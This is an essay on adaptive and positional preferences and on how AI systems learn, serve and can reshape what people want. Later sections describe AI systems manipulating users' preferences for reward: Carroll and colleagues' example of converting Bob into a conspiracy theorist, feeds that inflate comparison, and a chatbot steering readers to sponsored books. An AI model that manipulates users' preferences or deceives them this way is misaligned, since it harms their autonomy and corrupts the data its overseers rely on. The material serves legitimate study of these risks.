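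Even if we exclude envy, we still have to decide whether to count the distress it causes. Suppose a family gains 10 units of welfare from a bigger house. Each of its twenty neighbours loses 1 unit because the house frustrates a wish not to fall behind, and another 0.4 from feeling miserable about it. If we count everything, the house lowers total welfare by 18. If we exclude the frustrated wish but count the misery, the house raises total welfare by 2. If we exclude both, it raises total welfare by 10.

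Excluding the misery seems hard to justify. A sleepless night is just as unpleasant when envy causes it, and wanting to sleep isn't hostile to anyone, so Harsanyi's reason for ignoring malice doesn't apply. But counting the misery lets envy affect the total again. If each neighbour's misery were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the house would lower total welfare by 2, and the people who mind most about others' success would have stopped the family from building it.

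A government may be able to reduce the distress without stopping anyone from getting richer. For example, it could close websites like the Norwegian ones without deciding whether a wish for rank should count.

### Standards that don't depend on what people want

Nussbaum starts from what people are able to do and be. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She thinks a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. Education comes under the senses, imagination and thought, so the weaver was entitled to schooling whether or not she wanted it.

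But a capability is a real opportunity, and an adult may decline to use it. Nussbaum often compares a person who is starving with one who is fasting. If the evening classes are open to the weaver in practice, and no husband or employer would punish her for going, the approach gives no reason to make her attend. Her contentment can't excuse the school that excluded her, or a government that offers her nothing now, but it can explain why she stays at her loom. Nussbaum does support compulsory schooling for children, because a child who misses it loses opportunities she would have had as an adult.

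Out-earning one's neighbours isn't on the list, so if the salesman is above every threshold, falling behind them gives him no claim on anyone. But some of the thresholds depend on what other people have. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Nussbaum's entry on affiliation includes the social conditions for self-respect. A family that can't afford what everyone around it takes for granted may therefore lack a capability, even if its income would have been ample a century ago. The list covers a wish to appear in public without shame, but not the salesman's wish to be $5,000 ahead.

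Khader combines a standard of this kind with two other tests. She regards a preference as suspect if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we would expect it to change in better conditions. A nun's preference for fasting is not suspect if she had a comfortable upbringing, because she formed it in good conditions. The weaver's preference probably is suspect, at least if being able to read is part of basic flourishing.

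One advantage of this prediction is that people can check it. If a hundred women like the weaver visited the evening classes for a month and seventy enrolled, that would support the suspicion about many of them, but it would be weaker evidence about the thirty who didn't.

A change of mind does not by itself discredit the earlier preference. The householder's preferences would also change if she moved to a street of palaces, but that would not show that three rooms had been bad for her all along. Khader therefore needs the standard of flourishing to say which changes are improvements. Because that standard covers only basic flourishing, the salesman's preference passes her test unless he is ruining his health to stay ahead. The test also misses a woman who has internalised the same damage so deeply that better conditions would no longer change her mind.

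### Who may overrule whom?

All these filters can make it easier to justify overruling people. In *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash points out that when theorists deal with adaptation by placing tougher requirements on the desires that count, policies based on their theories become more likely to override what people actually want. For instance, if only fully autonomous preferences count, an official who is sure that the weaver's preference is not autonomous might see no harm in frustrating it.

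Qizilbash makes a similar criticism of libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's proposal to steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose. He argues that the highly idealised preferences it relies on can't guide a planner in practice, but could in principle justify intervention in many cases. This combination is dangerous because a planner who can't find out what the weaver would want under ideal conditions may substitute her own opinions.

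Enoch tries to limit this danger. He distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the final say over one's life, and he thinks that forcing the weaver to attend classes could still deny her the final say even if her preference doesn't reflect her deep commitments. An autonomy deficit removes one of the usual reasons against interfering, but it is not itself a reason to interfere. Other reasons against interfering remain, such as the cost of the policy and the difficulty of knowing a preference's history. He adds that someone who picks the best of several bad options has not consented to having only those options. So even if the weaver gladly chose the loom over domestic service, she did not consent to the school excluding her.

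Khader replies that development workers who suspect a preference is harmful should discuss it with the person, and be prepared to find that they have misunderstood her or have too narrow an idea of a good life. Khader also opposes describing people with such preferences as lacking autonomy, because this invites others to disregard what they say. Talking to the weaver might reveal things that none of the filters would, such as that she would like to study arithmetic but has no interest in history, or that she is afraid of looking stupid in front of younger women.

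Such conversations aren't always between equals. If the charity also buys the weaver's cloth, she may agree to the classes to keep a customer. Deliberation is safer when she can refuse without losing anything and the charity would change its plans because of what she says.

A government may not need to filter the salesman's preference. If it taxes high earnings because his efforts to get ahead harm his neighbours, it can fully count his wish to out-earn them and weigh the harm against it. The paternalism objection applies only if the government limits his hours for his own good.

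The table sets out how each filter treats the two preferences.

| Filter | The weaver's contentment with little schooling | The salesman's desire to out-earn his neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Elster's reversal condition | Blocks it, unless her ranking changed because she learned something | Lets it through, because his options did not change |
| Colburn on covert influence | Blocks it only if she could not accept the real explanation | Lets it through if he admits that he wants to be ahead |
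| Enoch on injustice | Blocks it, unless she has made it her own | Lets it through, unless the inequality wrongs him |
| Harsanyi's exclusion | Lets it through | Blocks it if it is envy, though his distress may still count |
| Nussbaum's capability list | Does not let it excuse a lack of schooling, but lets her decline real opportunities | Gives it no weight, unless falling behind costs him a basic capability |
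| Khader on basic flourishing | Treats it as suspect and a reason to talk to her | Lets it through, unless it threatens his basic flourishing |

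## What an AI system can learn from choices shaped by comparison

People need to know that the salesman wants to out-earn his neighbours before they can decide whether that wish should count. An AI system that learned from his job choices might record only that he turned down a more pleasant, lower-paid job. The simplest explanation is that he likes money, and a system that adopts it may predict his choices well as long as he stays on the same street.

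### Three ways to learn preferences

Chatbot developers mostly use ratings to learn what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In a common version, if three quarters of raters prefer one answer to another, its score should be about 1.1 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 3. The ratings come from one period, so the scores do not automatically change when people's preferences do.

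Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person values from their behaviour. A researcher writes down a range of possible reward functions, which are formulas for how much a person values each outcome. She works out what someone with each formula would do and keeps the formula that best fits what the person did. If a driver always pays $5 to save twenty minutes, the system infers that twenty minutes are worth at least $5 to him. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that this method and RLHF both assume that a single objective can represent people's preferences and that its authority doesn't change over time.

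Other systems learn from each user's history. Many recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, treat a click as a reward. A personal assistant might instead keep a running estimate of what its user values. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, each new estimate is a weighted average of the previous one and the user's current values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the current values get a weight of 10%.

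Social comparison can affect the data in all three methods. For example, a rater choosing between two household budgets may prefer the one that lets her keep up with her own neighbours.

### A worker the system gets wrong

The worker in Model 2, who compares her consumption with other people's, shows how this can mislead an AI system. The calculation is an illustration, not a result from the AI literature.

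While others work 2/3 of the time, so does she. Suppose a system records her hours and assumes that she cares only about her own consumption and leisure. It gives her the utility function k ln(c) + ln(1 − c), where k is the weight she puts on consumption. Someone with this function would work k/(1 + k) of the time. She works 2/3 of the time, so the system sets k to 2 and infers

utility = 2 ln(c) + ln(1 − c).

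This fits her behaviour perfectly until other people change theirs. If their consumption falls to 0.4, the system predicts that she will still work 2/3 of the time, but she will actually work 0.6 of the time.

The system also misjudges what would be good for her.

| | Everyone works 2/3 | Everyone works 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual utility | −2.20 | −2.08 |
| The utility the system infers | −1.91 | −2.08 |

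The two rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. She would gain if everyone cut back to 1/2, but the system counts this as a loss. If her union proposed a shorter working week for everybody, an assistant relying on the inferred function would advise her to vote against it.

Watching more people like her would not reduce the error, because a thousand workers who all compare themselves with each other will all work 2/3 of the time, and averaging their choices still gives 2/3.

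Watching how she responds to a change in her wage would not be enough either, because the hermit who needs 1/3 to stay alive would respond in the same way. A system that assumed she had the hermit's utility function would still count the shorter week as a loss, since a hermit gains nothing when other people cut back.

### Data that would expose the mistake

A change in what others consume would expose it. Suppose the system allows for comparison by using k ln(c − vC) + ln(1 − c). It records that she works 2/3 of the time when C is 2/3, and 0.6 of the time when C is 0.4. Only k = 1 and v = 0.5 fit both observations, and these are the true values.

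In practice, the system would need to know whom she compares herself with and what they consume, and a shopping assistant may have no such records. The others' consumption must also change for a reason that doesn't affect her directly. If they consume less because of a recession, she might work less only because her employer has less for her to do. A lottery win next door, as in the Dutch study, would be a much better test.

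Even this test fails when comparison doesn't affect behaviour, because a system can then predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what people would prefer. In the version of Model 1 where everyone works half the time whatever the others do, a system that ignored comparison would infer ln(c) + ln(1 − c), which fits all their choices. It would count everyone cutting their work to a third of the time as a loss (−1.50 against −1.39), when the change would be a gain (−0.95 against −1.04).

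The remaining option is to ask people. Solnick and Hemenway's method would work here, because a question can specify what everyone has. If the worker says she would rather everyone worked half the time than two-thirds of it, her answer contradicts the function the system inferred from her hours. Developers who collect ratings could include questions like this. However, Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or price them. It would be safer to ask in several ways and check that the answers agree.

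Updating the estimate from her history is of limited use. Suppose an assistant with a learning rate of 0.1 estimates how much she wants to work. When others cut their consumption to 0.4, its estimate falls from 0.667 to 0.660 after one update and to 0.623 after ten. The estimate eventually reaches the right figure, but the assistant hasn't learned why she changed, so its estimate will be wrong again the next time her neighbours' spending changes.

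### When the system changes what people want

Suppose the system that observes the worker also runs the feed in which she sees how other people live. If it shows her people who consume 0.8 and she starts to compare herself with them, she will work 0.7 of the time and her utility will fall from −2.20 to −2.41. If the system then updates its estimate of k, it will get 2.33 instead of 2 and conclude that she cares more about consumption than it had estimated. A retailer would profit from this feed, and its data would suggest that it was giving her what she wanted.

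A feed that maximised her satisfaction would do the opposite. If it showed her people who consume 0.4, she would work 0.6 of the time and her utility would rise to −1.83. But if she wants to keep up with her neighbours, and not just to feel that she has, the feed would only hide from her that she is behind.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models this kind of influence. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the state of the world, and one fixed reward function evaluates the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and people in different states can evaluate the same event differently.

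In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would hate the first one and give it −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each new theory +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, it does best over three or more steps by converting him. If it goes by his original preferences, it leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by all the preferences he could come to have.

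They compare eight objectives that designers could give a system.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in her old wants or make her later self miserable |
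| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | It gives up on improving her preferences beyond that, and can still encourage unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | It may permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It can still encourage influence, and makes the system less capable |
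| Privileged reward | Whichever preferences the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change her for the worse |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version of her that the system could bring about | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. RLHF for chatbots is close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Training a reward model once and then optimising for it can amount to initial reward.

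Optimising for initial reward can harm a person even if the system gains nothing by changing preferences it will never use. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life if he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to hate it.

Shortening how far ahead the system plans rules out influence that is rewarded only much later, as with Bob, but it is not a complete solution either. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it ignores the user's later disappointment.

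The last objective in the table is the most cautious. A policy passes only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no system at all. Suppose an assistant could find the householder extra work so she can afford five rooms. Before the palace went up, she would have refused the longer hours, so the plan fails by her earlier preferences. Talking her out of wanting the rooms might fail by her later ones. The assistant could still get her a cheaper mortgage on her current house, since both versions of her would welcome that.

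Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. The examples also assume that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, so more data would not remove the difficulty. Paul faces much the same difficulty in choosing between art school and business school.

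They also note that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem welcome. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with the weaver's evening classes, many people would want the system to influence her. So designers can't decide whether an influence is acceptable just from how a person's ratings change.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build on this model but think an objective that usually recommends doing nothing is of little use. In their view, influence on people's preferences is normal and often good, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that a system should improve a person's well-being, as best the system can estimate it, within five limits.

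Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. One example of such conflict is someone who works to support a family until the work begins to harm the family. The idea fits the salesman well if he wants to have supper with his children but keeps working late to stay ahead of the neighbours, although it doesn't help if he has stopped caring about having supper with them.

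Reflective endorsement requires that the person would not strongly regret what happened when she looks back at the end. This protects someone who buys a house in a rich neighbourhood and later wishes she hadn't. But like final reward, it doesn't protect the lawyer, whose preferences have changed so much that she endorses the hours she once would have refused.

Bounded influence covers some of these cases by limiting how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline. The baseline could be what would have happened with minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would have done. Suppose the worker would otherwise have compared herself with people who consume 2/3. A feed that makes her compare herself with people who consume 0.8 uses up some of the permitted influence. But the limit also protects wants that she would have picked up from her neighbours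 without any AI. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or other structural harm. Such a baseline could stop an assistant from doing much to revive the weaver's interest in school.

Under epistemic integrity, the system must not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences. A feed that showed only luxury homes would break this rule if it led people to overestimate how well others live, but an accurate feed would not, even if it made people want more.

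When the system is uncertain about a person's preferences, it should give more weight to keeping their options open. An assistant that didn't know whether the worker wanted income for its own sake or to keep up with others might advise her against a large mortgage, because it would commit her to long hours either way.

Kanwal and Tran did not test these limits in an experiment or simulation. They also do not specify how large the permitted changes should be, how to measure preferences or which baseline to use. These decisions largely determine what a system may do about wants that come from comparison.

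### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Tomašev and colleagues simulated what might happen if everybody had a personal assistant and social norms kept changing. Their standard set-up has 1,000 simulated users, each with values represented by 60 numbers. At each step, four influences move a user's values: random exploration, the average values of the people she is connected to, her assistant's estimate of her past values, and a set of values that would suit current conditions. A user does better when her own values, and the values her assistant acts on, are closer to this last set.

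In their simulations, Tomašev and colleagues varied alignment strength, their term for how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards her past values. They also varied how fast the assistant updates its estimate, how much users influence each other and learn from their surroundings, and whether conditions change gradually or through sudden shocks.

As conditions drifted, users whose assistants pulled on them more strongly fell further behind and did worse. After an extreme shock, users with an alignment strength of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with 0.5 stayed badly adapted. The second group kept using their assistants because each assistant still matched its user, even though both were out of date. Faster updating reduced the problem. Social influence helped when users' values varied a lot at random, because following others averaged out the noise. But a separate mathematical analysis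 found that when two groups need different values, very strong social influence pulls both towards an average that suits neither.

For a single user and steady drift, they derive a formula for how far her values lag behind conditions:

lag = drift × (a + r) / (r × w)

Here a is the alignment strength, r is the assistant's learning rate and w is how fast the user learns from her surroundings. With the default values (a drift of 0.002, a = 0.1, r = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be with no pull from the assistant. Raising a to 0.4 increases the lag to 0.20, and then raising r to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.07.

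This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that new conditions show which values are best and that assistants pull people towards old ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful and that holding on to past values can then protect people. For example, if comparison with their neighbours leads everyone on a street to spend more, an assistant that keeps reminding one householder of what she used to find sufficient might help her.

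Social influence in the simulations also differs from comparison in Models 1 and 2. Users become more like their neighbours, but nobody is worse off just because a neighbour has more. We can therefore learn something from the simulations about imitation and habit, but not about positional preferences. The simulations also use no data from real people.

### Have AI systems changed people's aspirations?

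A partial search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured whether AI assistants change how much people spend in total, or how much income or consumption they regard as enough. The search did not cover studies of AI companions or of recommender systems shifting preferences, so relevant experiments may exist. Some related experiments could be mistaken for evidence about aspirations.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose one free book. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change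 which book people choose, but it didn't test whether a chatbot can make them want more books or spend more on them.

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how influence can contaminate the data a system learns from. People who used the persuasive chatbot were about six times as likely to pick a given sponsored book as a given ordinary one, although the sponsored books had been chosen at random. A system that took these choices at face value would infer a strong liking for the sponsored books. When the researchers offered people $1 instead of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. So the choices of people the chatbot had persuaded looked about as sincere as anyone else's.

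Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured spending in seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer. The effects on sales ranged from none detectable to a 16.3% rise, which came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. More people bought something, but the average value of a purchase hardly changed. Customers without the chatbot had no live help, so the rise may partly reflect the value of getting an answer. The experiments don't show whether customers spent less elsewhere or came to want more.

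Two other trials studied people's goals. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 people to an AI career coach, a written questionnaire or no support. Two weeks later, those with the coach reported more progress than those with no support, but not significantly more than those with the questionnaire. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) compared five chatbots among 543 people and rated how specific the participants' goals were. Someone can make progress towards a goal, or state it more precisely, without becoming more ambitious.

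To test whether a shopping assistant changes people's aspirations, researchers could give one to a randomly chosen group for six months and ask everyone, before and after, what income they considered enough. They could also vary whether the assistant mentioned what other customers had bought. If people's answers rose only when the assistant mentioned those purchases, comparison would be a likely cause.

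## Whose preferences, and which version of them, an AI system should serve

Even if an AI system knew everything the householder wanted, and why, it would need a rule for acting on that knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests, or moral values that she or her society holds. Suppose the householder tells an assistant to get her the biggest mortgage it can, because she wants five rooms.

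| What the assistant follows | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Find the largest loan, even if she could never repay it |
| Her intentions | Find a loan that covers five rooms and that she can afford |
| Her revealed preferences | Notice that she looks at palaces every night, and find her more of them |
| Her informed preferences | Work out whether she would still want five rooms if she knew how soon she would get used to them |
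| Her interests | Check what the repayments would do to her health and her time with her children |
| Moral values | Consider what the purchase would do to other people as well |

Gabriel gives three reasons why revealed preferences are not enough: people choose things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and their preferences adapt. On adaptation, he cites Sen's remark that people who have had hard lives and few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. A system that learned from their choices would learn partly from the effects of discrimination. Gabriel adds that such people mistakenly believe they aren't entitled to hope for more. That fits Jayamma but not the bookseller, who would turn down medical school without any false belief about what she deserves. Gabriel also discusses only wants that have shrunk and leaves out those that have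 grown.

Gabriel also has doubts about informed preferences. The system would have to correct the preferences it observes, so it would no longer simply be learning from people. And as Hume argued, someone can be fully informed, reason well and still aim at anything, including harm to herself. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also have worthwhile aims, and so would not spend her life counting blades of grass. Gabriel thinks this idea is too contested to build into AI. He favours moral principles that combine several of the six targets, and thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

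### Now, earlier or later

Suppose Paul, from Voorhoeve's example, asks an assistant whether to go to art school or business school. If the assistant judges each life by the preferences he would have while living it, banking scores 1 and life as a struggling artist scores 0.8. If it uses his present preferences, art still scores 0.8 but banking scores only 0.3. But if the assistant still used those scores after he became a banker, it would keep trying to turn him back into an artist.

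Voorhoeve also considers averaging a person's preferences, weighted by how long he has held each one. Suppose Paul was an artist for thirty years, has been a banker for ten, and now rates the struggling artist's life at 0. The weighted average is 0.6 for art and about 0.48 for banking. An assistant that followed this average would sign him up for evening classes in art appreciation, which he now thinks are worthless.

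Some changes of taste don't cause this trouble. In another of Voorhoeve's examples, a hedonist plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but later comes to prefer steak. She wanted whichever meal she would enjoy more, so an assistant should change the booking. If the householder only ever wanted to feel comfortable at home, the assistant can treat her wish for five rooms the same way. The lawyer is more like Paul if, at twenty-five, she would have hated the idea of becoming someone who gladly worked eighty hours a week.

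Voorhoeve sets aside preference changes that come from oppression or unduly limiting circumstances, because these might discredit the later preferences, but not changes that come from friends or social surroundings. On his approach, the lawyer's new preferences are as respectable as her old ones, while the weaver's may not be.

An assistant can avoid some of this difficulty because it gives advice at a particular time. Before Paul chooses, it can tell him that he would probably be happy as a banker but would have to stop caring about art. He can then decide how much that matters to him. This seems better than any formula for combining the scores, but it requires a moment of choice. The lawyer may never have had one, since her preferences changed gradually over fifteen years.

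### When one person has learned to want less and another more

Suppose a city uses an AI system to divide $80,000 a year between two pensioners with no other income. One is a retired cleaner who regards $20,000 as enough, and the other is a retired banker who regards $60,000 as enough. As in Model 3, each person's satisfaction is the logarithm of her income divided by her standard.

As with the villager and the lawyer, equalising satisfaction favours the person with the higher standard, so the cleaner gets $20,000 and the banker $60,000. Maximising their total satisfaction gives each $40,000.

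Equalising satisfaction also preserves the difference in their habits, because a system that divides money every year partly creates the standards it measures. Suppose that each year people's standards move halfway, on a logarithmic scale, towards the income they actually have. With $40,000 each, after three years the cleaner will regard about $36,700 as enough and the banker about $42,100. Standards seem to fall more slowly than they rise, so the banker might in fact stay dissatisfied for much longer. With the unequal division, each gets what she regards as enough, so neither standard moves, and the system's data will still show the banker needing three times as much.

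Both rules assume that the system can compare the two women's satisfaction. Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) explains why this is difficult for preference-satisfaction theory. The theory starts with a separate ranking for each person, and the cleaner's ranking doesn't show how her position compares with the banker's. One popular solution is to ask about extended preferences, which also cover whose tastes one would have. For example, would you rather be the cleaner on $40,000, with her modest standard, or the banker on $40,000, with hers?

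Many people would presumably rather be the cleaner, which suggests that the banker is worse off, but someone who admires expensive tastes might disagree. Greaves and Lederman argue that, depending on the version, this approach conflicts with people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons unsettled, or has other strange implications.

Voorhoeve suggests using a list of goods that people with different values recognise as important, such as health, leisure, wealth, family life and the development of one's abilities. The goods would have the same weights for everyone, so the cleaner and the banker are equally well off on $40,000 as far as money goes. The obvious objection is that this ignores how each of them sees her own life. Voorhoeve replies that once preferences can change, no preference-based measure fully respects people's own views either. Another advantage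 of his approach for dividing public money is that nobody gets more because they have learned to want more.

### Assistants for people who are keeping up with each other

Suppose every worker in Model 2 has her own assistant, which knows her utility function perfectly. Each assistant would correctly advise its user to work 2/3 of the time as long as the other workers do the same, so separate assistants would keep the arms race going.

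A single assistant serving everyone could advise them all to work half the time. But each worker would still gain by working more than the others, so the assistant would deceive her if it said that working half the time was best for her individually. It would therefore need each worker to agree to a joint plan, and some may not agree.

Suppose half the workers join, and the assistant takes into account how the rest will respond. It serves its members best by having them work 0.6 of the time, and the others then work about 0.66. Utility rises from −2.20 to −2.17 for members and to −2.14 for non-members. People who stay out gain twice as much as people who join, so a voluntary scheme would have trouble keeping its members.

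A compulsory scheme would hurt some people. Another woman may really have the utility function that the AI system in the previous section wrongly attributed to the worker. She also works 2/3 of the time, but a limit of one half would make her worse off. The system can't tell the two women apart by their hours, so it would have to ask them.

The model also leaves out employers and customers, who would notice if a whole town cut its hours. The same method would let landlords' assistants raise rents together. Unions and legislatures have procedures for authorising joint action and hearing the people it affects, but an assistant that quietly coordinated millions of users would have no such authority.

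The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he also considers giving less weight to motives such as envy, since not everybody can have positional goods. This is close to Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences.

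The effect of ignoring envy depends on whether the system sets a rule for everyone or advises one person. In Model 2, the best common working week is one half whether or not the system counts the wish to keep up, because when everyone consumes the same amount, comparison always halves their effective consumption. But if an assistant ignored one worker's wish to keep up and told her to work half the time while everyone else worked 2/3, she alone would be worse off.

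Russell has also defended adding up everyone's utilities against the worry that people's values differ. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies that an AI system that did this would follow Chinese people's values when its choice affected only them, follow Americans' values when it affected only Americans, and make trade-offs when their preferences conflicted. Social comparison makes choices that affect only one group rarer, since a family in Shanghai may see American families' kitchens online and come to want similar ones.

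### If everyone had grown up together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious kind of idealisation, in which a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want under better conditions. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together" (LessWrong, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge.

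The condition about growing up together changes people's reference groups. Suppose two streets have equal numbers of people like the worker in Model 2, except that the people on one street earn three times as much per hour. If people compare themselves only with others on their own street, everyone works 2/3 of the time. If they had grown up together and compared themselves with the average of both streets, the poorer people would work 5/6 of the time and the richer people about 0.61. The poorer people's utility would fall from −2.20 to −3.58, and the richer people's would rise.

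Growing up together could also have the opposite effect. Children who knew each other well might care less about who was ahead, or might agree to share more equally. Full information doesn't settle which would happen, so someone has to choose what kind of shared upbringing to imagine, and that choice could largely determine what the extrapolated people want.

The requirement that wishes converge is more helpful with positional preferences. The salesman wants to out-earn his neighbours, and if they want to out-earn him, those wishes conflict and Yudkowsky's proposal would presumably exclude them. A wish that nobody should fall far behind might survive. The proposal could therefore set aside some positional wants without anyone having to judge them envious. It gives less guidance on how to weigh wishes that do not converge, and the cleaner and the banker may disagree about who should get the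 money.

It also idealises each person partly by making her more like the person she wishes she were. This suits the householder if she wishes she didn't care about palaces, but it is less reassuring for Friedman's obedient wife, whose upbringing has taught her to wish she were even more obedient.

### Standards for a role and reasons for a preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are useful evidence about what people value but should not be the target of alignment. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They say a good assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets the user's values change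 without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. Such an assistant would explain both careers to Paul and leave the decision to him.

The standards are harder to apply to positional wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think disagreement matters less when a system does little harm to outsiders, because each group can use its own standards. But if the householder builds two more rooms, twenty neighbours may each mind a little. An assistant that had to avoid every such harm could hardly help anyone buy anything nice, while one that ignored them all would keep the arms race going. So the people negotiating the standards would still have to decide whether complaints like the neighbours' count.

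People who have learned to expect little may also ask for little when they negotiate. Suppose a town's weavers and cloth merchants negotiate what a shared assistant should tell weavers about prices. Weavers who have never thought of asking what the cloth sells for in the city may agree to a standard that withholds that price from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a stronger test, under which a standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The weavers could reasonably reject the standard in this example even if they never think to do so, but then somebody else has to work out what they could reasonably reject.

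In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that when someone puts her career before her relationships, her preferences look the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They propose that AI systems use "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons and social commitments as well as their preference rankings.

Klingefjord and colleagues use a chatbot to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they think deserves attention, such as whether she could talk to a mentor she trusts, rather than recording slogans. Participants then judge whether following one value rather than another would make a person wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair. That is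 impressive for such a divisive question, although people can find a process fair even if their preferences have adapted to injustice.

The method counts something as a value only if it is more than a means to an end, so it leaves out acquiring wealth. If the salesman says he wants to earn more because he wants his neighbours' respect, an assistant could suggest easier ways to get it, such as coaching the local football team. If he says he just likes being ahead, his wish would pass the test, because it is not a means to anything else. Edelman and colleagues also want models to pick out things that most people would recognise as legitimate values, which might exclude his wish. But then the majority would be filtering his preferences. The weaver could describe her devotion to her craft in detail without the system learning what she might have cared about if she had gone to school.

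Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical. Developers more often write principles in ordinary prose, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Edelman and colleagues object that such principles can be too vague to settle a case. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Similarly, an instruction to care about users' well-being and respect their autonomy would not settle whether to find the householder a mortgage or ask why she needs the rooms.

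### Whose judgements go into the training data

Researchers first developed RLHF to learn from one person, but developers now almost always pool ratings from many people. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recent work shows that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system in which each option gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

Suppose a chatbot's developers ask a hundred raters how much a couple should spend on their wedding, and give a budget one point each time a rater prefers it to another. Sixty raters rank $30,000 first, $15,000 second and $5,000 third. The other forty rank $15,000 first, $5,000 second and $30,000 third. If the developers compare only the two larger budgets, $30,000 wins by 60 points to 40. If they include all three, $15,000 wins with 140 points, against 120 for $30,000 and 40 for $5,000. The winner changes even though no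 rater has changed their mind and none ranks the added budget first. In both cases, a chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring answer would advise every couple by a standard that some of the raters reject.

Unequal amounts of data can make this worse. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes a hypothetical assistant that learns from academics' past reviews of research papers. Senior professors have more time and write more reviews, so the assistant learns to help people like them. They then use it more, and it learns still more from them. In this example, an initial advantage of 10% grows to 40% after fifteen rounds. This shows how the gap could grow, but not how large it is for any real chatbot.

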